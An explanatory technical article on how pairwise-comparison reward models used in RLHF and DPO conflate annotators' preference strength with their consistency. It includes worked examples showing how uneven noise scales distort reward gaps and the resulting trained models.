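# Preference strength, annotator confidence and exaggeration in pairwise comparison reward models

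## What does a pairwise reward model learn from a choice?

A reward model is trained on human judgments to give each output of an AI system a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train the system or to pick the best of several outputs. The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator, often a paid contractor, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The label doesn't record how much better it is. Yet the difference between the two answers' scores, called the reward gap, can be small for one pair and large for another. The size of the gap comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that links the gap to how often people choose one answer over the other. People pick A over B more often when A is much better, but also when A is only a little better and the difference is easy to see. How far a reward gap reflects the strength of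 a preference depends on which of these explains the frequency.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human feedback to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Annotators watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose one in three to five seconds. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict scores, even when a computer supplied the true score of every clip. This was probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

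Another reason to use comparisons for language models is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ratings would show how much better one answer is, not only which is better, but Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* notes that they bring calibration problems, since one person's four out of five may be another's three. Many labelling interfaces do ask for a degree, such as "much better", but developers commonly reduce the reply to "A" or "B" before training. The label then records only which of the answers shown the annotator preferred, and both may be wrong.

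### From labels to a reward model

Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning. Gaps also add up. If 70% of people choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, the formula implies that 84% will choose A over C, though real choices need not follow this pattern.

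To build the reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and attaches a small final layer that outputs one number at the end of an answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his book, derives the training loss from the formula by asking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0. If the chosen answer is ahead by 3, the loss falls to 0.05, and if it is behind by 3, the loss rises to 3.05. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs.

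Suppose now that many annotators judge the same pair, that a share p of them choose A, and that the gap d for this pair can take any value. The average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = p, or

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

This quantity is the log odds of the vote share. A 70% share gives log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85, and a 95% share gives log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. For one repeated pair, the fitted gap therefore contains no information beyond the vote share. A unanimous vote has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

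### From a reward model to a trained system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this rewards quirks of the reward model, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model, the aim is to maximize

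average reward − λ × KL(π, π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and λ, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that, for a given prompt, the best solution gives an answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). A reward gap of d thus multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/λ). At λ = 0.5, the gap of 0.85 multiplies them by about 5 and the gap of 2.94 by 361, so the sizes of the gaps matter here. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of the same scores, in which the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

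*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Solving the expression above for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's, so the reward gap is λ times the difference between their log ratios. DPO uses this gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the same log-odds result applies to it.

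### Where the formula gets its shape

The logistic curve follows from a particular model of how people err, called random utility. It assumes that each answer has a fixed reward, which the annotator perceives with some noise. The annotator compares r(A) + ε(A) with r(B) + ε(B) and picks the answer with the larger sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes random utility models as a popular family of choice models that differ in the distribution of the noise.

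Let the two noise terms be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a hump with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The annotator chooses A whenever ε(B) is smaller than d + ε(A). For a given value t of ε(A), this has probability exp(−e^(−(d+t))). Averaging over t with the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) gives

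P(A chosen) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt.

Substituting s = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity. The integral equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is σ(d), the Bradley-Terry formula.

Nothing in the story fixes how large the noise is. If every noise term is T times as large, the same steps lead to σ(d/T). With b = 1/T this becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(b × gap).

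The factor b is the consistency parameter, and T = 1/b is the annotator temperature. Most papers write b as β, and some call b itself the temperature. When the gap is 1, an annotator with b = 3 chooses the better answer 95% of the time, one with b = 1 73% of the time, and one with b = 0.2 only 55% of the time. An annotator with b = 0 chooses at random. The usual reward model sets b to 1 for everyone, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that b cannot be determined from choices without outside calibration.

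Noise can come from differences between annotators, not just from inconsistency within each one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each annotator decides without randomness but that annotators have different biases, so chance enters when the developer draws one of them. They add that the same formula can be derived by placing the randomness in the act of judging. A 70% vote share for A may therefore come from people whose own choices vary, or from a crowd in which seven out of ten people always choose A and three always choose B.

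The Gumbel distribution is chosen largely for convenience. Thompson and Singh (1967) gave a psychological argument for it. If a sensation is the largest of many small stimuli, it often follows a Gumbel distribution, whereas an average of stimuli follows a normal one. Normal noise leads to a slightly different curve, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two usually fit data about equally well. Other assumptions matter more. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time however obvious the choice, since people slip even on easy comparisons. Under that assumption, a 70% share corresponds to a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85, and a 95% share corresponds to an infinite gap instead of 2.94, because 95% is then the highest share possible. Lambert's description of Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation,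 "not a law of nature", seems right.

### Strength, consistency, confidence and what people report

An example can help separate four things that are easy to confuse. A guest stays at the same hotel every month and chooses her room at the desk. On the first floor, the two rooms differ only in that one has a kettle. On the second floor, one room faces a quiet courtyard and the other faces a loud street, but the key tags don't show which is which, and she tends to forget.

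Her preference strength is how much better one room is for her, as shown by what she would trade for it. She would pay €1 a night for the kettle and €40 a night for the quiet. Her choice consistency is how often she makes the same choice when offered the same pair again. Say she takes the kettle room on 19 visits out of 20 and the courtyard room on 14 out of 20. Her stated confidence is how sure she tells the clerk she is that she picked the right room, and her stated strength is the degree she reports, such as "slightly better" or "much better". For any two of these four, one can be high while the other is low.

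| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Strength and consistency | The quiet is worth €40 to her, yet she picks the courtyard room less reliably than a kettle worth €1. |
| Strength and stated confidence | She is certain that she wants the kettle room, and would pay €1 for it. |
| Strength and stated strength | She calls the kettle room "much better" so that the clerk will hold it for her. This is exaggeration. |
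| Consistency and stated confidence | She declares every time that she knows which key is the courtyard room's, and is wrong on 6 visits out of 20. This is overconfidence. |
| Consistency and stated strength | She takes the kettle room almost every time and truthfully calls it "slightly better". |
| Stated confidence and stated strength | She tells the clerk she is unsure which room is the quiet one, but that the quiet one is much better. |

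She chose the kettle 19 times out of 20 (95%) and the quiet 14 times out of 20 (70%), so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would give the kettle a reward gap of 2.94 and the quiet a gap of 0.85. The kettle's gap is about three and a half times as large, although she would pay only a fortieth as much for it. In the formula σ(b × gap), b is much lower on the courtyard floor because she cannot see what she is choosing there. A fit that fixes b at 1 treats the whole difference between the two percentages as a difference in reward.

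The same problem arises when annotators compare language-model answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to an answer. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Both would win nearly 100% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry would treat them as equally important. The example is hypothetical, but it assumes only that annotators notice both mistakes.

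### One label per pair

The formula is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone modelled comparisons with normally distributed noise. Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model a year later, as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The Elo system, which is still used for chess ratings, is closely related.

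Chess players meet many opponents, often more than once. Some uses of the formula in AI also have many comparisons per competitor. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons in the chatbot arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Each model has over 26,000 matches on average. In reward model data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. But estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

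If each pair has only one label, its vote share is always 0% or 100%, and the log-odds result would make every reward gap infinite. This doesn't happen because developers usually train on the data only once, and because the network computes each score from the text, so whatever it learns from one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. If detailed answers beat terse ones in 70% of otherwise similar comparisons, the network can lower its loss by scoring the detailed answers about 0.85 higher, even though no pair appears twice. In practice, a reward gap therefore reflects how often one kind of answer is chosen over another across comparisons that the network treats as alike, made by different people on different prompts.

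Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Recovering the true rewards from those probabilities requires the further assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers. This assumption fails in the hotel example, because the noise changes when the guest changes floors.

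## Can choices alone separate strong preferences from consistent ones?

The hotel guest took the kettle room more reliably than the courtyard room because she could see the kettle. Someone with only a record of her choices can't discover this, however many nights she stays. Choices depend on b × gap, the product of consistency and preference strength, and many combinations of the two give the same product. This matters little if b is the same everywhere, because every gap is still known up to a common unit, but it becomes a problem when b differs between prompts or pairs.

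### Doubling the gaps and halving the consistency

The proof takes one line. Choose any positive number c, multiply every reward gap by c and divide b by c. The probability of choosing A over B becomes

σ((b/c) × (c × gap)) = σ(b × gap),

which is what it was before. Every possible set of labels is therefore exactly as likely as before, and no quantity of labels can favour one version over the other. An annotator with b = 1 and gaps of 1 and 3 chooses the better answer 73% and 95% of the time. So does an annotator with b = 0.1 and gaps of 10 and 30. In statistical terms, b and the size of the gaps are not separately identifiable, because other values would produce the same distribution of observations.

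This does not depend on the logistic curve. In the random utility model, multiplying all the rewards and all the noise by c never changes which answer has the larger sum of the two. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for reward models that use normal noise and predict an average reward and a spread for each answer. Scaling all the averages and spreads together leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate strength from disagreement, even though the model has a number for each. Bradley-Terry avoids the ambiguity only because it fixes the noise in advance.

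Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a second kind of label. A judge looks at one answer at a time and marks whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Setting the bars at 0 and 1 defines the unit. An answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the average is again 1 but the spread is 2. In their experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supplied these labels, so the unit came from those models' scores. If such a model learned from choices, its own unit has the same problem.

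### One unit for everything, or one for each prompt

If b is the same for every comparison, the usual fit, which sets b to 1, returns b times each true gap. The answers are still ranked correctly, so best-of-N sampling picks the same ones as it would with the true rewards. In RLHF the best policy depends on the reward divided by λ, so a developer can cancel the extra factor by multiplying λ by b.

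Whitfill and Slocum consider someone who judges a language model by adding up, over all prompts, the average reward of its answers. They prove that two sets of rewards rank all possible language models identically if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for all prompts, plus a constant that can differ between prompts.

Choices don't guarantee a shared unit. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a heteroskedastic Bradley-Terry model, meaning one in which the amount of noise varies:

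P(A chosen over B) = σ(gap / q(prompt)).

Here q is an annotator temperature that depends on the prompt rather than the person. An unclear request, for example, may raise it. Multiplying q and all the gaps for one prompt by the same factor does not change any choice probability, and the factor can differ from prompt to prompt. Choices therefore determine only the ratio gap / q.

Suppose one answer to a medical question is better than another by 4, with q equal to 4, and one poem written for another prompt is better than its alternative by 1, with q equal to 0.5. Annotators choose the better medical answer 73% of the time and the better poem 88% of the time. An ordinary fit gives the medical answers a gap of 1 and the poems a gap of 2, so the gap between the poems looks twice as large as the medical one when it is really a quarter as large. The relative sizes of gaps within each prompt are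 still correct, provided that q is the same for all its pairs. Collecting more votes won't reveal the mistake, because annotators never compare a medical answer with a poem. Khorasani and colleagues show that known margins in reward units can determine q under certain conditions, but a prompt with only one pair, the usual case in their training data, never meets them.

### The impossibility theorem

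In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a spelling fix and a medical correction both win nearly every comparison. To show why this matters for training, they extend the example to two language models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B is slightly better on two others, so B wins on two of the three prompts. But if the correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better overall by 99.6. Labels that record only which response won leave out the size of each win.

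Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can use order-only labels, however many there are, to pick the most preferred language model from every set of candidates under every possible preference. The proof needs only two candidates, which differ on two prompts. Candidate 1 is better on the first prompt and candidate 2 is better on the second. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers candidate 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers candidate 2. They collect identical labels, so any method that uses only those labels and candidates must pick the same candidate for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

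Training does seem to involve trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be ordinary training noise, but they are also what we would expect if training improved some prompts at the expense of others.

The theorem assumes that each label shows only which answer is preferred, without error, so repeating a comparison would add nothing. Whitfill and Slocum apply the result to RLHF and DPO in general, which goes a little too far, because real annotators make mistakes and those mistakes carry information. If the noise were the same on both prompts, the developer who cares more about the first prompt would see more consistent choices there, and the two data sets would differ. Bradley-Terry uses this information, but only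 by assuming a noise distribution.

If the noise can vary by prompt, choices alone again cannot separate strong preferences from consistent ones. Suppose the first developer has gaps of 4 and 1 on the two prompts, with noise scales q of 4 and 1, and the second has gaps of 1 and 4, with noise scales of 1 and 4. The ratio of gap to noise is 1 in all four cases, so both developers see votes split 73% to 27% on both prompts. Their data are indistinguishable even with unlimited labels, although their best candidates differ.

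### One label per pair

All this assumes that the developer knows the choice probabilities. With only one label per pair, the developer has to estimate them with the network, so the size of a gap depends partly on which pairs the network treats as similar.

Suppose a reward network can't distinguish two equally large groups of comparisons. Annotators choose the better answer 95% of the time in the easy group and 55% of the time in the hard group. Fitting the groups separately would give reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.20, which average 1.57. The pooled share is 75%, so the network gives every pair a gap of 1.10. This is below the average and makes the preferences in both groups look equally strong. A larger network that could separate the groups would produce different gaps from the same labels.

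Too much flexibility causes the opposite problem. A network that could distinguish every pair would fit each label as if it were a unanimous vote and push each reward gap towards infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite gap overwhelms the KL penalty at any λ, so the best policy never produces the losing answer. This can happen even when the underlying preference is not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. They argue that ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this because in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps its gaps finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model.

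When the votes would send the gap to infinity, no finite estimate exists without a regularizer. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the strength of whatever regularizer the developer adds. For example, adding a penalty of (k/2) × d² to the loss for one unanimous pair with gap d gives a best gap of 1.6 at k = 0.1 and 3.4 at k = 0.01. The annotators' votes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the regularizer.

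Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, removes the infinity. They trace the problem to the log odds, which stretch vote shares near 100% without limit. Going from 95% to 98% adds about as much reward as going from 50% to 73%. IPO uses the vote share itself in place of its log odds. It maximizes the probability that the trained model's answer beats one from the distribution that supplied the training answers, minus λ × KL. If there are only two possible answers, sampled equally often, and a share p of people prefer A, the best policy satisfies

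log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) = (p − ½) / λ.

A unanimous vote for A raises the log-odds of A against B by 0.5/λ, a 95% vote by 0.45/λ, and a 70% vote by 0.2/λ. At λ = 0.5, a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by 2.7, whereas DPO would increase them without limit.

This keeps the trained model close to its starting point, but it doesn't measure preference strength. With one label per pair, the IPO loss is the squared distance between the left-hand side above and 1/(2λ). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this target is a constant. The spelling fix and the medical correction have the same target, so only the network's generalization can make their gaps differ.

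### When the choices do not fit the formula

Real choice probabilities may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, but developers fit it anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the average training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, where each pair's weight is how often annotators compare it. Training therefore looks for the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities under this weighting. Showing annotators a different mix of pairs can change the rewards even if nobody's preferences have changed.

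When the true probabilities follow Bradley-Terry, the fit recovers them, but they don't necessarily measure preference strength. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula holds whenever the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two distributions. An answer's reward is then the log of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. A developer can arrange this by pairing the outputs of a good generator with those of a bad one. Bradley-Terry fits such data perfectly, but the reward measures how typical an answer is of the good generator rather than the bad one, so a harmless verbal habit of the good generator could earn a large reward.

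A worse failure is possible when people attend to some differences more than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

log odds = η + β × gap,

where both η and β may differ from pair to pair. Here η is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format, and β is an attention multiplier that does the work of b. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people pay a cost for taking in information. The higher the cost, the lower β. An even vote may then mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to see. A fluent but subtly misleading answer belongs in the second group.

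If β is the same for all pairs and there is no default tendency, limited attention only rescales the rewards. If β varies, the fitted rewards can be in the wrong order, which Xing calls a projection reversal. In the example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare each pair equally often and have no default tendency. The table uses one of the scales for which Xing confirms the reversal.

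| Comparison | True gap | β | Log odds | Actual vote | Fitted gap | Fitted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.1 | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.0 | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.1 | 75% |

Every majority favours the better answer, yet the fit puts B above A. The reason is that fitted gaps must add up. The log odds of A over B and of B over C sum to 2.4, but the log odds of A over C are only 0.4, so no set of scores can match all three. When the log odds are small, the fit is approximately a least-squares compromise, which minimizes

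(r(A) − r(B) − 0.4)² + (r(A) − r(C) − 0.4)² + (r(B) − r(C) − 2.0)².

Setting r(C) = 0 and the slopes to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 0.8 and 2r(B) − r(A) = 1.6, so r(A) = 1.07 and r(B) = 1.33. The exact fit gives r(A) = 1.0 and r(B) = 1.1, which also ranks B above A. B ranks highest because annotators easily see that it is better than C, whereas A's larger advantage over C is hard to notice.

More labels only make this wrong answer more precise, and a richer model doesn't correct it either. Xing proves that if each pair may have its own β and there are no default tendencies, any rewards that agree with the direction of every majority fit the data perfectly. If η may also vary freely, any rewards will fit. Low attention also means that even the direction takes many labels to learn. When β × gap is 0.1, no method can find the better of two answers with 95% reliability from fewer than about 320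 labels, and halving β quadruples that number.

Some evidence suggests that human votes fail to add up in this way. If one score per item fully explained the votes, the log odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) would sum to zero. In the example they sum to 2.0. Xing tested 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from the chatbot arena. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can explain made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). As Xing says, mixing different prompts and voters can also produce nonzero sums, so this doesn't show that attention is the cause. The misfit is also small, which supports Bradley-Terry as a description of average votes. But the loop test can't detect noise that varies only by prompt, because if q divides all the log odds for a prompt equally, every loop for that prompt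 still sums to zero.

### The same problem in economics

Economists fit the same kind of model, usually called logit, to people's choices between products or means of transport. Each attribute, such as price or speed, gets a coefficient that measures its weight in the choice. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a statistics software manual, cites the economist Kenneth Train for the point that a coefficient reflects an attribute's effect relative to the standard deviation of everything the model leaves out. Choices don't reveal that standard deviation, so each type of model fixes it by convention. Logit sets the variance to about 1.6. Setting it to 1 instead would divide every coefficient by about 1.3, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

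When researchers compare people, someone who seems to care less about both price and speed may just be harder to predict. Hess and Train (2017) explain that people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model get smaller coefficients for everything inside it. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that these differences in predictability account for much of what looks like variation in taste.

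In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups have the same tastes and differ only in noise. If they do, every coefficient in one group should be the same multiple of its counterpart in the other. For example, if one group has coefficients of −2 for price and 1 for speed, coefficients of −1 and 0.5 in the other would pass, while −1 and 1.5 would point to a difference in taste. Passing the test doesn't prove that the difference is noise, because the second group would make the same choices if it chose just as carefully as the first but cared half as much about everything.

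In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments to show that reported coefficients vary with arbitrary normalization decisions, and they give examples of papers that misread them. In a working paper, Davis and colleagues cite a warning from Hess and Rose (2012) that explicitly modelling differences in taste and in noise may still fail to separate them. The same warning applies to estimating b for each annotator.

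Ratios of coefficients within one person's choices are safer to interpret than the coefficients themselves. If b multiplies both the coefficient for a quiet room and the coefficient for price, dividing the first by the second cancels b and gives the value of a quiet room in euros. Reward models usually have no price coefficient to divide by.

### Where choice frequencies do measure strength

Using Bradley-Terry is well justified when the noise is roughly equal and the comparisons overlap. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result for a fixed set of items. If the comparisons connect all the items strongly enough, the fit determines their scores up to one added constant, and those scores converge on the right ones with enough data. The connection is strong enough if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. This condition also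 rules out the unanimous votes that make the estimated gaps infinite.

Under these conditions, the frequencies carry cardinal information. A gap of 2.94 is about three and a half times as large as a gap of 0.85, whatever the value of the common b. Similarly, the zero and the size of a degree in Celsius are conventions, but one temperature rise can still be twice as large as another.

According to *ResponseRank*, a neural reward model can compare items meaningfully only where similar training comparisons connect the items or their features. A feature that occurs on many prompts can help put those prompts on a common scale, given an extra assumption. Suppose people value brevity equally in medical answers and in poems, and the fitted gap for brevity is 0.25 on medical prompts and 0.50 on poems. Medical choices must then be twice as noisy, and doubling all the medical gaps would put the two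 on the same scale. The choices can't confirm the assumption that people value brevity equally in both.

The noise doesn't have to be exactly equal, either. If q never varies by more than a factor of 2 between prompts, any gap more than twice as large as another will still come out larger. Real differences in importance may well be much larger than that. The hotel example misleads so badly because her choices are about 140 times as consistent, per euro at stake, on the kettle floor as on the courtyard floor. We can't tell from choices alone whether annotators' noise varies by a factor of 2 or of 140. Finding out takes another measurement, such as response times or what people would pay for the better answer.

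## When does a distorted reward scale change the trained model?

If every reward gap is too large or too small by the same factor, a developer can correct this by changing the KL coefficient λ. If the factor differs between prompts, the damage depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt depends only on their order, but the sizes of the gaps matter when training one model on many prompts, weighing risks or adding up several rewards.

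### An uneven scale shifts effort between prompts

Recall that the best policy for each prompt is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes standard RLHF as logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average of the starting policy and a distribution built from the rewards. The reward r and the KL penalty weight λ affect the trained policy only through the ratio r/λ, so a developer who tunes λ by looking at the results will compensate for a uniform scaling of the rewards without knowing it.

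Now take two prompts with two possible answers each. On both prompts, one answer is better by 2, but the annotators' noise scale q is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, so the learned gaps are 2 and 0.5. The table shows how often the best policy gives the better answer if the starting policy picks each answer half the time.

| Rewards used | λ | Better answer, prompt 1 | Better answer, prompt 2 | Total KL |
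|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 88% | 88% | 0.66 |
| Learned | 1 | 88% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Learned | 0.25 | 99.97% | 88% | 1.02 |
| True | 1.5 | 79% | 79% | 0.36 |

With the learned rewards and λ = 1, the model improves much less on the second prompt, although the stakes are equal. Lowering λ to 0.25 fixes the second prompt but moves the model much too far on the first, and no single λ gives 88% on both. Whitfill and Slocum note that a KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. The model moves equally far in the second and fourth rows, but on average it gives the better answer 79% of the time with the true rewards and only 75% with the learned ones.

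### When prompts compete

In the table, the better answer gains on both prompts because the policy can change on one without affecting the other. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps on one may hurt on another. In the previous section, an ordinary fit turned a true gap of 4 between two medical answers into 1, and a true gap of 1 between two poems into 2. Suppose a change to the parameters makes the model give the better medical answer but the worse poem. The true reward changes by 4 - 1 = 3, but the learned reward changes by 1 - 2 = -1, so training discourages a change that would improve the model.

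It's unclear how often training meets such conflicts. Whitfill and Slocum's evidence is the DPO run in which 27% of validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, and on some of them the loss rose throughout training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 27% may simply be the error rate on the validation labels. DPO usually starts from the same model that its loss uses as π₀, so every pair starts with an implied reward gap of zero and a loss of 0.69. The loss then ends higher exactly when the trained model's implied reward favors the response that the label rejects. If annotators split 73% to 27% on every pair, a model that learned every majority preference would produce about the same figure without doing worse on any prompt to do better on another.

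Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, examined how learning to solve one maths problem affects a model's performance on others. Early in training, the parameter changes needed for different problems were nearly orthogonal, so improving on one problem barely affected the others, but the changes overlapped more later. If preference data behave similarly, an uneven reward scale would at first mostly make responses to some prompts improve more slowly than others, and conflicts between prompts would matter more as training went on. However, results from maths problems with right and wrong answers may not apply to requests for poems or medical advice.

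### Uses that need only the order

If all the answers to a prompt have the same noise scale, it divides every reward gap between them by the same number. Best-of-N sampling therefore still picks the same answer, even if the scale differs between prompts.

Sun and colleagues build a more general argument on this. They call a learned reward order consistent if it ranks any two prompt-answer pairs in the same order as the true reward does. Such a reward equals the true reward passed through some strictly increasing function, which they argue is sufficient for optimization by sampling. Their condition is stricter than best-of-N requires, because it also covers answers to different prompts.

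With a KL penalty, RLHF can train a different model when the reward scale is distorted, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 4. Best-of-N picks the same answer under both sets of rewards because it uses only their order. But if the KL penalty has weight λ = 1 and the starting policy gives each answer equal probability, the optimal RLHF policy gives the top answer 67% of the time under the true rewards and 94% under the learned ones.

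Sun and colleagues needed only the order of the rewards, so they also tried replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier predicted from one answer at a time whether that answer had won its comparison, and its log odds served as the reward. The researchers compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models in place of human annotators, and judged each learned reward by the answer it ranked highest out of 500. The classifier did better overall and was more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These results support using the classifier to select answers, but they provide no evidence about the sizes of its reward gaps, because picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their order.

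### Uses that need the sizes of the gaps

*ResponseRank* gives the example of choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Knowing the order of the outcomes isn't enough to make this choice.

Suppose a model is asked about a drug dose and can either answer from memory or refer the user to a pharmacist. Its answers from memory are dangerously wrong 5% of the time. Compared with the referral, a correct dose is better by 1 and a wrong dose is worse by 50. Answering from memory is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 on average, so the model should refer the user. Suppose also that 73% of annotators prefer the correct dose to the referral and 99% prefer the referral to the wrong dose. The learned reward gaps are then 1 and 4.6, and answering from memory appears to be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4.6 = +0.72. The reward model ranks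 all three outcomes correctly but still favours answering from memory, because the 4.6 gap reflects how often annotators agree rather than how harmful the wrong dose is.

Adding rewards together causes a similar problem, and this one affects best-of-N too. Suppose answer A is more helpful than B by 1 but less safe by 2, so B is better overall. If the noise scale is 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, the learned gaps are 1 and 0.5, so A gets the higher total.

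One response is to put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group of answers to a prompt, then adds the results. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts this method because normalizing the sum instead lets the reward with the largest scale dominate. Separate normalization stops label noise from setting the weights, but it gives the two rewards equal weight, which isn't right here either. With only A and B in the group, helpfulness contributes +1 for A and safety contributes −1, so A and B tie even though the safety difference is twice as large.

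### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, applies this kind of normalization even when there is only one reward. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

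advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

As Vojnovic and Yun point out, advantages stay the same if we add a constant to all the rewards in a group or multiply them by a positive number. A noise scale that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels out. In the two-prompt example, a group with one good and one bad answer gets advantages of +1 and −1 on both prompts, whether the learned gap is 2 or 0.5.

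The division also removes real differences in importance. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The second set produces these advantages whether its rewards are close together because the answers are about equally good or because the annotators were noisy.

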